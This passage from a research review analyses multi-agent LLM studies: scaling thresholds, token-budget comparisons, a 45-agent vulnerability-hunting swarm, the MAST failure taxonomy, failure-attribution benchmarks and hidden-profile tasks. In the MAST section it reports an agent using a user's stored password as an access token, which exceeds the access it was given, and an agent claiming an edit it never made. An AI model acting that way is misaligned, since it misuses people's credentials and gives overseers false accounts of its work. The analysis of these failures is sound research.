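Kim and colleagues conclude that the gains from adding agents disappear once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, and they regard this as their most robust conclusion. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but coordination still adds overhead. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in a centralised team, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. In later tests of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 rose only from 45% alone to 48% in its best team,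 while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

This looks like a real tendency, but 45% isn't a reliable cut-off. OpenAI's models already averaged 46.5% on Finance Agent when working alone, and centralised teams raised that to 79%. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged just 34.4%, yet no type of team gained even one point on average. A low baseline leaves room for improvement, but the task may still not divide well among agents.

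The threshold is one regression coefficient, 0.040, divided by another, 0.236. The first has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data barely constrain the threshold. The claim depends on the interaction between the single agent's success and the number of agents. The p-value for that interaction rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once the researchers allow for the small number of benchmarks. They support the claim with the p-value for the single agent's success by itself, which remains at 0.004, but that result shows only that teams tend to do well on the tasks that single agents do well on.

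Chance could also produce part of the pattern. The researchers used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so each individual success rate has a margin of error of about 20 points. If a single agent gets a lucky score on 20 tasks, a team of equal ability will probably score lower, and coordination will appear to be the cause. The small average losses on SWE-bench Verified are also hard to distinguish from no difference. Averaging over models helps only partly, because every model attempted the same 20 tasks.

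Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly described 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on these two subsets. Comparing the single agent with the best of the four teams, using their published rates, gives the same figure (15 out of 16). But when the single agent's score is low, picking the best of four noisy team scores makes an apparent gain likely.

### What the equation can predict

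The full regression by Kim and colleagues leaves about 63% of the variation in success rates unexplained (its cross-validated R², the share it accounts for, is 0.373). The researchers fitted the equation to four-fifths of the configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every configuration.

Most of what the regression explains has little to do with coordination. An equation using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, and sixteen further parameters raise it only to 0.373. The regression also uses a single value per architecture for overhead, efficiency and each of the other coordination measures, regardless of the benchmark. It therefore can't separate the effect of overhead from anything else that distinguishes, say, a hybrid team from a centralised one. An R² of 0.373 is respectable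 for such varied tasks, but it doesn't show that these measures cause teams to succeed or fail.

The equation also identifies the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a rule based on model capability alone. This is useful if the task resembles one of the six benchmarks and the model resembles one of the nine. The held-out configurations came from those same benchmarks, so the researchers had already fitted the equation to other results on the same tasks. They acknowledge that the equation has trouble predicting absolute success rates on a benchmark left out entirely.

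The equation also wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. The predicted success rate was 56%, but hybrid teams achieved between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team was best in every case. Three cases on one benchmark are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a good reason to compare architectures directly before choosing one for a new model.

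Some developers now include team evaluations in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports multi-agent evaluations on ProgramBench and BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. It also covers both benchmarks in separate sections outside the multi-agent part.

### Equal reasoning budgets without tools

Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford tried to control computation more tightly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They tested models without tools on multi-step text questions from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They set reasoning budgets ranging from 100 to 10,000 tokens. A single agent could use the whole budget, while five kinds of team had to divide it among their agents.

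With a cap of 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best type of team, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the scores were almost equal, at 42.6% for single agents and 42.3% for teams whose members had different roles. Teams scored higher at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither single agents nor teams had enough tokens to reason usefully.

Single agents and debates with the same token cap didn't use the same number of tokens. With a 10,000-token cap, a single Qwen3 agent used about 1,460 tokens per MuSiQue question and got 27.1% right, while a debate used about 4,470 and got 24.4% right. The clearest exception to the general result was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where, with a 5,000-token cap, a debate scored 47.0% and a single agent 41.9%. However, the debate used about three times as many reasoning tokens according to Google's counts, which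 Tran and Kiela found unreliable.

They also offer a theoretical argument, related to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof about agents that share the same evidence. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything available to the single agent, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

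where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of *C* could always write the messages itself and then answer from them, so it could never do worse than a reader who saw only the messages.

The argument assumes an ideal reader, but real models may overlook a fact in a long context that they would notice in a short message. It also assumes that a worker's message depends only on *C*, which isn't true if the worker uses a tool to find something that wasn't in *C*. The finance workers used tools this way, so the Stanford result doesn't contradict the finance result.

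Tran and Kiela tested the first limit by corrupting the model's written reasoning, but not the question, and then having the model answer from the corrupted version. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, a single agent scored 24.3% and a team working in sequence scored 21.7%. At 70%, the team led with 22.5% to the single agent's 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words also gave the team a small lead, but deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences didn't.

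A likely reason is that the procedure corrupted only the agents' reasoning, so the short written results that the team's agents passed to one another could have served as partial backups. The experiment used one model, Qwen3-30B, and one team design. It also replaced most of the agents' reasoning with random words, which rarely happens in practice. The experiment supports the idea that dividing work can protect against a badly degraded context, but it doesn't show how often ordinary contexts become that bad.

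The single agent did better overall, but the sequential team correctly answered many questions that the single agent got wrong. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the team. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes helped the team find an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response.

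With no cap on reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a newer model, scored about the same on MuSiQue alone (49.1%) as in a sequential team (48.9%).

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Searching for software vulnerabilities suits a large team because agents can look in different places, and if one misses something, the others' work isn't affected. In August 2026, Anthropic described a swarm of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects. The agents had the same instructions and shared a forum, but each had its own virtual machine. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

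Using Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 per million tokens for the swarm and 3.2 for the independent agents. (A swarm using Opus 4.8 found 41.)

Much of the difference came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to each project's core directories, but roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside them. Anthropic considers the yields per token comparable within the core directories. Dividing half of the swarm's findings by all its tokens gives about 4.9 per million, which is still higher than the independent agents' 3.2, but a count of only 21 could vary a lot by chance.

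The two methods had just 12 findings in common, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the swarm found 254 vulnerabilities that the independent agents missed, while the independent agents found only 9 that the swarm missed, so running independent agents after a swarm would have added little in this case.

Anthropic reports that agents in the swarm built their own tools and began to specialise in particular types of flaws, and it predicts that such coordination will eventually outperform uncoordinated search. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of communication from the effect of letting agents choose where to search, because the swarm had both a forum and that freedom. A third group of 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum would show how much the communication contributed.

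## What goes wrong in recorded runs, and can the fault be traced?

Success rates can show that a team did worse than a single agent, but finding out why requires reading the traces, as Khatua and colleagues did with 50 failed coding runs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues at Berkeley did this on a larger scale and for more kinds of work in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They produced a list of 14 failure modes, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), and a collection of labelled traces, MAST-Data.

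### How the Berkeley group built its list

The researchers began with more than 150 traces from five software frameworks for running teams of agents. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent uses a planner and several specialists to fix bugs. In the AppWorld system, a supervisor directs a separate agent for each app, such as Gmail or Spotify. The AG2 traces are conversations about maths problems.

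Expert annotators read the traces without a prepared list of failures. They described each problem they saw, compared it with earlier descriptions, and continued until new traces stopped adding new kinds of problem. Three annotators then checked whether they could apply the resulting list consistently. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

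κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who nearly always answered "absent" would agree most of the time even if they didn't understand the failure modes.

On the first five traces, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators discussed their disagreements and rewrote, merged and split the modes, then reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The published figure of 0.88 matches the average of these last two rounds, so it appears to cover three people and ten traces. It is good evidence that people who have worked on the definitions together can apply them in the same way, but a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. It also doesn't show whether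 a failure mode caused a run to fail, because annotators can agree that a mode is present even when it is harmless.

The 0.88 also doesn't apply to most of the data. The peer-reviewed version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, far more than experts could read by hand, so Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model as an LLM judge to label traces in place of people. With examples in its prompt, o1 agreed with the experts on 94% of decisions, for a kappa of 0.77. This implies that about 74% agreement would be expected by chance, since (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.77. o1 found 77% of the failure modes that the experts had marked, and 83% of those it reported were ones the experts had marked. But these scores for o1 come from the last round of the agreement study, which had only five traces.

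### The modes in actual traces

The 14 modes fall into three groups. The shares below are percentages of all the labels assigned.

| Group | Latest version | Earlier version | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | 42% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32% | 37% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
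| Task verification | 24% | 21% | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks |

Step repetition was the most common failure mode in the earlier version, accounting for 17% of labels. In one run, HyperAgent had to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The planner wrote the same paragraph of analysis twice, and the navigator, which searches the code, announced the same search twice. The agents never reproduced the bug. They started on unrelated steps to find something to edit, and the planner finally decided to wait for a reply from the user.

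A mismatch between reasoning and action accounted for 14%. In one case, HyperAgent's navigator found the cause of a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks code for errors, and drafted a fix. But it sent the planner only the name of the file and some placeholder code, and the planner began investigating how to fix the bug.

Failure to ask for clarification accounted for 12% of failures. In one case, a user of the AppWorld system wanted five-star ratings for every song in their Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent needed an access token, a temporary credential that an app issues after login. The supervisor didn't have one. Instead of asking how to get one, it looked up the user's stored passwords, and the system used the password as the token.

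Agents rarely ignored each other's input outright, at least according to the labels (0.2%). The published example of this failure comes from a separate peer-review system. The agents had to work out how many hours a painter had left after finishing five of 12 rooms, at seven hours per room. One agent answered 14, and another correctly answered 49. The first agent reviewed the second's solution, accepted most of it, objected to a correct subtraction, and kept its answer of 14.

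Together, the two modes of weak verification accounted for 13%. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed every review but accepted illegal moves, because the reviewing agents checked little beyond whether the code compiled and had comments. In an AG2 run, the agents had to find a missing quiz score from eight known scores and an average of 70. They counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130, when the correct answer is 60. None of the known scores was above 100, but neither agent questioned the result.

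Some failure modes are hard to tell apart. In another HyperAgent run, much like the Pylint case, the navigator thought of a fix and didn't pass it on, but the researchers labelled this failure as withheld information. That mode had under 2% of labels in the earlier version, so its share depends heavily on which of the two labels an annotator prefers. In a third run, an agent reported an edit to Flask, a web framework, that it hadn't made. Khatua and colleagues would probably call this a broken commitment, but MAST lists it under premature termination.

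### Inter-agent failures aren't the largest group

System design is the largest group of failures in both versions of MAST, and in the latest it leads by about 12 points. MAST therefore doesn't show that multi-agent systems fail mainly because of what happens between agents, though it is often cited as evidence that they do.

The shares differ between versions because the sample changed. The earlier shares come from just over 200 traces and the latest from 1,642, which include runs with the open models Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, still gives the older split, as approximately 42%, 37% and 21%.

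The inter-agent group is also broader than coordination failure as defined at the start, because it includes drifting from the task and acting against one's own reasoning, which an agent can do when working alone. In one AG2 run, the agents correctly found that a man had spent $4,500 at a market, then calculated how much he had left and gave that as the answer. In the earlier version, drift and reasoning mismatches made up 21 of the group's 37 points. Restarted conversations, unasked questions, withheld information and ignored input made up the other 16. Some labels in the other groups might involve coordination too, such as an agent taking over another's role. So no group's total gives the share of failures due to coordination.

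### Counting labels

Successful runs also have failure labels. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. Their percentages are consistent with 30 runs of each. Successful ChatDev runs averaged 1.0 labels and failed ones averaged 1.35. For MetaGPT, the averages were about 1.1 and 1.3. A label is therefore weak evidence about why a particular run failed.

The researchers suggest that some failure modes are more "fatal" than others, because withholding information and not recognising when to stop appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. But their percentages correspond to only two runs with the first mode and four with the second. Incorrect verification appeared in about 10 of 38 failed runs and 4 of 22 successful ones, so a run can succeed despite it.

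The mix of labels also depends on the framework. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 78% of ChatDev's labels were in the system design group and 10% in verification, compared with 24% and 61% for MetaGPT. ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing, which may be why it had fewer verification failures. It also repeated steps in 96 traces, while MetaGPT did so in 35.

Weak models contribute more labels to the totals because they fail in more ways per run. Of the 1,887 labels in 400 traces from the two open models, 1,381 came from CodeLlama-7B, a small model that was already old in 2025. The totals also depend on the tasks chosen. When AG2 ran GPT-4o, inter-agent misalignment made up 60% of the labels on school maths problems but 38% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A different selection of tasks could therefore have reversed the overall ranking.

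Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from system design and that better models alone won't remove them. Their main evidence is that changing prompts and team structure raised success rates while the model stayed the same. This supports the claim about design, but the claim about better models is a prediction they couldn't test, since the collection contains nothing newer than the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families.

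### Which agent, and at which step?

A developer with a failed run needs to know what to change, but a list of failure modes doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Failure attribution means trying to find which agent caused the failure, and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this task with a dataset called Who&When.

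The dataset has 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches, files and other tools. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and the logs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and specialists for tasks such as web browsing, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues define the target through a hypothetical correction. Write Z(τ) = 1 if run τ failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Replace the mistaken action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, and call the resulting run τ^(i,t). The pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if

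Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest is the answer.

Three experts created the labels by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total, and judging which error was decisive. They did not rerun the tasks. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations and settled those through discussion. Their instructions also differed from the formal definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the agent with the most serious one, which isn't necessarily the earliest. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent, so every run in the dataset has one labeled as responsible.

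Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures with GPT-4o as the judge. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the full log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads the log from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers mistaken. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. The table gives accuracy when the judge didn't know the correct answer to the original question.

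| Procedure | Agent, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, short logs | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

The all-at-once judge named the right agent about half the time, well above chance. All three procedures did worse than random guessing at identifying the exact step in the short logs. Step-by-step reading scored highest on the Magentic-One logs, at 8.8%, but that is about five runs, compared with two for the all-at-once judge. The best reported averages are 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and these include runs where the judge had the correct answer to the question.

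The judgements were more useful taken together than individually. All three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as Magentic-One's most frequent source of decisive errors. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, even though many of the individual judgements were wrong.

### Later judges and later datasets

Newer models do much better, but they still often miss the step. *CatchBench* (2026) gave failed runs to eleven judges under the all-at-once procedure, and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 45%. In separate repeated tests, the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50%.

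*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best published step accuracy on the short Who&When logs. Its method maps how the steps in a run influence one another. With Claude Opus 5, it identified the agent at fault in 71% of the short logs and the faulty step in 55%. Step accuracy was 53% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 54% with Claude Sonnet 4, so little of the gain came from using the newest model. On the long Magentic-One logs, step accuracy was only 29% (17 of 58 runs).

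Counting near misses raises the scores. In *DeFA* (2026), step-by-step judges found the exact step at fault in 22% to 27% of the Who&When runs but came within three steps in about 60%. The 60% figure is less impressive because about two-thirds of the logs have ten steps or fewer, and a window of three steps on either side can cover most of a log that short. Zhang and colleagues left the short logs out of their near-miss analysis for this reason.

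A perfect score might not mean much either, because the experts were so unsure. Who&When Pro, a larger successor, avoids this problem by using runs that failed after an error was deliberately injected, so the cause is known. But injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *BLADE* (2026) therefore tests methods on both kinds of failure and removes construction data that would reveal where the injected errors are.

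Some runs fail even though no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of Qwen3.5-27B on a tool-use benchmark. The researchers decided that the agent's behaviour hadn't caused 12 of the failures, and removed those runs from the test. In the other 88, they marked the steps that contributed to the failure. Under the Who&When instructions, an annotator would have had to blame an agent in the 12 excluded runs too.

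### Correcting a step and running the task again

A judge that only reads the log has to infer what would have happened if a step had gone differently. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) presents a systematic method for this, called CHIEF. It builds a graph of which steps depend on which, then has the model check whether each suspect step started the problem or inherited it from an earlier one. But the model is still judging what would have happened, without testing it.

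Replaying a run with one action changed directly tests whether that action caused the failure. In the Spotify case, a researcher would restore the system to the moment before the supervisor looked up the passwords, replace that action with a question about how to get a token, and let the agents continue. If they then rated the songs, the lookup would be a much more likely cause than if they failed again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for requiring this kind of test, as its title indicates.

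One successful replay isn't enough, because agents don't behave identically each time and the original run might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The comparison should be with replays from the same point without the correction:

effect of the step = success rate with the correction − success rate without it

If eight of ten replays succeed with the step corrected and seven of ten succeed without the correction, the step made little difference and the first run was mostly unlucky. In a related approach, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose its action at one step again, runs the rest of the task, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Restarting from an early step also gives the agents a new chance at every later one, which can make early steps look more important than they were. The method includes a rule to correct for this. Its evidence so far comes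 from artificial cases in which the researchers knew the true cause.

Replay also requires a copy of the environment at every step. That is practical for a repository or a simulated phone, but much less so for agents with real email accounts, because no one can undo a message's effect on its recipient.

The definitions also differ in how later steps behave after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), the agents carry on as they normally would and may make further mistakes. Suppose a programmer agent and a tester agent make unrelated errors, either of which is enough to fail the task. Under the first definition, the programmer's error is decisive if it came first, because the correction also repairs everything after it. Under the second, the tester may well repeat its error, in which case the task would still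 fail if only one of the two steps were corrected. *Who Broke the System?* allows for this by defining a decisive step only if correcting some single step would have changed the outcome.

### Clashes without a mistaken step

The idea of a decisive error is harder to apply to coordination failures, because every action can be reasonable by itself. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, one model made way for an ambulance by moving right and the other by moving left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Changing either model's move alone would clear the path.

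This run contains no mistakes, so it has no decisive error if a decisive error must be a mistake. If any step whose correction would rescue the run counts, there are two, and the usual rule blames whoever moved first. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps may qualify and chooses the earliest because the benchmark does. It also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues do, that exactly one agent acts at each step, so the rule can't pick a step if both drivers move at once.

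Dividing the blame solves only part of the problem. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values for steps that interact. A step's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome from correcting that step, taken over every order in which the steps could be corrected. For the programmer and the tester, whichever correction comes second turns failure into success, so each gets a value of ½, which seems fair. For the two drivers, the first switch clears the path (+1), but if the other driver then switches too, the path is blocked again (−1). Each driver is first in one order and second in the other, so both values are zero, even though either driver could have cleared the path by switching alone.

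Larger groups can have failures that no single correction would repair. In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 agents each created a branch with the same name. Renaming one agent's branch would have left the other 17 in conflict. The obvious repair is a naming rule, but the agents needed it before any of them acted, so it doesn't correspond to a step in the log.

Injecting errors into successful runs doesn't settle such cases. If an experimenter makes one driver switch sides, the experimenter will record that switch as the error, even though the other driver could have adapted. *DeFA* notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. For a clash of conventions, a more useful answer would include both actions and the missing agreement, but a judge scored on identifying one agent and one step gets no credit for the additional information.

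## Why do agents that exchange information still reach wrong answers?

A group of agents can have all the facts it needs, exchange many messages and still reach the wrong answer. To get the right answer, the agents must share what they know, recognize which facts matter and combine them correctly. Any of these steps can fail, and the final score doesn't show which one did.

### Choosing between two job candidates

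Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that all members share point to the wrong option and each decisive fact is known to only one member. Suppose four agents must hire either Ana or Ben, and every fact below counts equally.

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has ten years' experience | Ana | All four agents |
| Ana has excellent references | Ana | All four agents |
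| Ana interviewed well | Ana | All four agents |
| Ben has the right degree | Ben | All four agents |
| Ben speaks the main client's language | Ben | Agent 1 |
| Ben has run a similar project | Ben | Agent 2 |
| Ben can start immediately | Ben | Agent 3 |
| Ben has trained junior staff | Ben | Agent 4 |

Ben has five points in his favour and Ana has three, so the group should hire Ben. But each agent sees three points for Ana and only two for Ben. If they voted before discussion, all four would choose Ana.

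All four agents have reason to prefer Ben only after three of the four private facts are shared. If only agent 1 shares its fact, about the client's language, the other three see a tie and agent 1 still prefers Ana. An agent that praises Ana's references makes her look better supported without adding evidence, because the others already knew about the references.

Human groups also often reach wrong answers after exchanging information. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies, which found that groups discussed facts all members knew much more than facts only some members knew. These groups were also far less likely to find the right option than groups whose members had all the facts.

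### Facts that nobody mentions

Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026. Four Claude agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group chose the better option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. Groups using those other models did worse than a coin toss, so the shared evidence misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

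The solo results show that the facts weren't too hard to weigh up. Anthropic doesn't report how many failures occurred because agents didn't share their private facts and how many occurred because agents ignored the facts that others shared.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested that distinction with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water, so the leaders must combine these facts to rule out the bridge.

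Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The best groups, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. Discussion helped less in larger groups, adding 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one with seven. However, groups of five or more were tested on new tasks, with only five tasks for each group size, so the tasks may explain part of the decline.

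Li and colleagues made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised the scores of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6% and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the starting scores are far below the models' benchmark averages, which were 32% for GPT-4.1 on four-agent tasks and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash overall. But the scores after disclosure show that the agents could combine the facts once they had them.

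Asking agents to disclose what they knew worked less well. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 47% when instructed to share all their information, and 37% when told that others might know different things. A GPT-4.1 agent given all the facts scored 73%. The standard prompt may have made disclosure harder, because it limited messages to one or two sentences and didn't mention that the agents had different information. With the facts split the same way, human groups reached 38.5% on these tasks after a 15-minute chat, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4.1 groups.

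*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct check by searching the agents' messages for the private facts. In two-round HiddenBench discussions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7% of these facts in full. The text-matching method misses paraphrases, but a separate reader of the full discussion chose correctly just 26% of the time, compared with 36% for a reader given only the question and options and 90% for one given all the facts. If paraphrases had conveyed the private facts, the reader of the discussion should have done better than the one given only the question and options.

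*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports a similar result for a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. A card that only one agent had initially picked was often missing from all of the group's submissions. Human groups brought up such cards more often.

Agents can also go wrong by exchanging opinions when they need to exchange evidence. In an experiment in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. If two connector types are equally common, each agent can honestly report a 50% chance that the connectors match, but the two reports together don't help determine whether they do. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a final reader gave the right answer in all 60.

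The problem persists in newer models. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents scored 43% on HiddenBench when the agents spoke in turn, compared with 95% when every agent had all the facts. They then added a controller that chooses who speaks next and whether to ask for evidence, ask for clarification or challenge the leading answer. With the best version of the controller, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100%, and 11 of 12 models did at least as well as they had with all the facts.

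Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the controller's option to bring in agents who had said little, which again suggests that undisclosed facts were the main problem. But the comparison with the all-facts condition isn't exact, because the published scores with the controller appear to come from 45 tasks and the comparison scores from all 65. The controller also uses extra computation to try out several possible next messages before choosing one.

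### Facts that agents hear but discount

Even when an agent shares a private fact, the others may give it too little weight. Imel and colleagues tested this with tasks that involve choosing among three options based on 12 facts. In one task, a hospital chooses a scanner supplier on price, electrical safety and repair times. A reader receives all 12 facts, each tagged with the names of the agents who stated it.

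In the version most like a classic hidden profile, each useful fact was tagged with one name and each misleading fact with four. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with the tags and 97.2% without them, although the facts and their order were the same. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also improved when the researchers removed the tags or shuffled them among the facts.

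In these tasks, four names attached to a fact were no better evidence than one, because the researchers had given the same facts to all four agents. The prompt didn't explain this, which makes the reader's mistake easier to understand. It often makes sense to give more weight to a claim with several independent sources, such as a fault that four inspectors each find separately. Where the widely held facts were the useful ones, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 11 points.

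Making agents more willing to trust a claim that only one of them makes is therefore not a general solution. Anthropic makes the same point by comparing its hidden-profile results with an experiment in which one of four scouts lied.

### Collecting data without solving the problem

Hidden-profile tasks involve only a handful of facts, so combining them is usually easy. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) makes that step harder. It has 30 algorithmic tasks and divides the input equally among 2 to 100 agents.

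The 30 tasks are divided equally into three levels. At Level I, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others, for example to find the largest number. At Level II, agents depend mainly on their neighbours, for example to calculate a running total. At Level III, any agent may need data from any other, for example to sort a list.

The researchers used six team sizes, three models and three means of communication (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files), which makes 54 configurations. They ran each configuration once on each of 30 tasks, for a total of 1,620 experiments.

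If *N* is the number of agents, ŷ_i is agent *i*'s answer and *y*\* is the correct one, then

success = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ŷ_i = *y*\*]

partial correctness = (1/*N*) Σ *q*_i

where 1[…] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *q*_i is a score from 0 to 1 for how nearly right the answer is. For sorting, *q*_i depends on how much of the list is in the right order. A run counts as a complete success only if every agent is correct. The third measure, relative coordination cost, is calculated like the relative drop in CooperBench: it is the share of a single agent's success that the team loses, where the single agent has the entire input.

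DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average success rate, at 36.9%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B at 8.2%. DeepSeek teams had 62% success and 88% partial correctness at Level I, and 12% success and 28% partial correctness at Level III. Liu and colleagues infer from the gaps between success and partial correctness that agents had gathered most of the information but couldn't integrate it.

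Partial correctness can't show whether agents received all the data they needed, because it is based only on their answers. An agent that knew only 60 of 100 agents' numbers might still estimate the overall average quite closely.

Liu and colleagues used message logs to classify failures in about 300 runs, and in 28.6% of them an agent had received all the data but still got the answer wrong. In one case, an agent counted 619 items instead of 620. In 41 runs with this kind of error, no agent had submitted too early, so missing data can't explain all the failures.

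Submitting too early was the most common failure, at 37.2%. In one 100-agent team, an agent submitted a checksum (a number that depends on every item in the data) after hearing from only 28 agents. In 29.9% of runs, agents submitted conflicting answers, and many runs had more than one kind of failure. Judging by the logs, agents often failed to integrate data, and they also often failed to notice how much of it they still lacked.

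### Leaders that nobody appointed

In some runs, one agent became the centre of communication without being told to. Liu and colleagues call an agent a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. At Level III, the success rate was 0% in runs with a leader and 33.3% in runs without one. At Level I, the difference was much smaller, with rates of 56.8% with a leader and 62.1% without.

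Liu and colleagues think the leader fails because the volume of data overwhelms it. To find the largest number among 20 agents, a leader needs only one number from each. To sort their lists, it must collect every number from every agent, put them all in order, and send back the complete result. If it makes one mistake, every agent that copies its answer will be wrong.

This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The researchers didn't assign leaders at random, so agents may have turned to a leader more often on the hardest tasks or in runs that were already going badly. The 33.3% is also hard to reconcile with the main results, in which even DeepSeek averaged only 12% at Level III.

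If leaders were overwhelmed, a full context window probably wasn't the reason. DeepSeek agents used 7.5% of their context window on average and 77% at most. A leader could have had room for all the data and still been unable to process it accurately.

### Coordination or reasoning?

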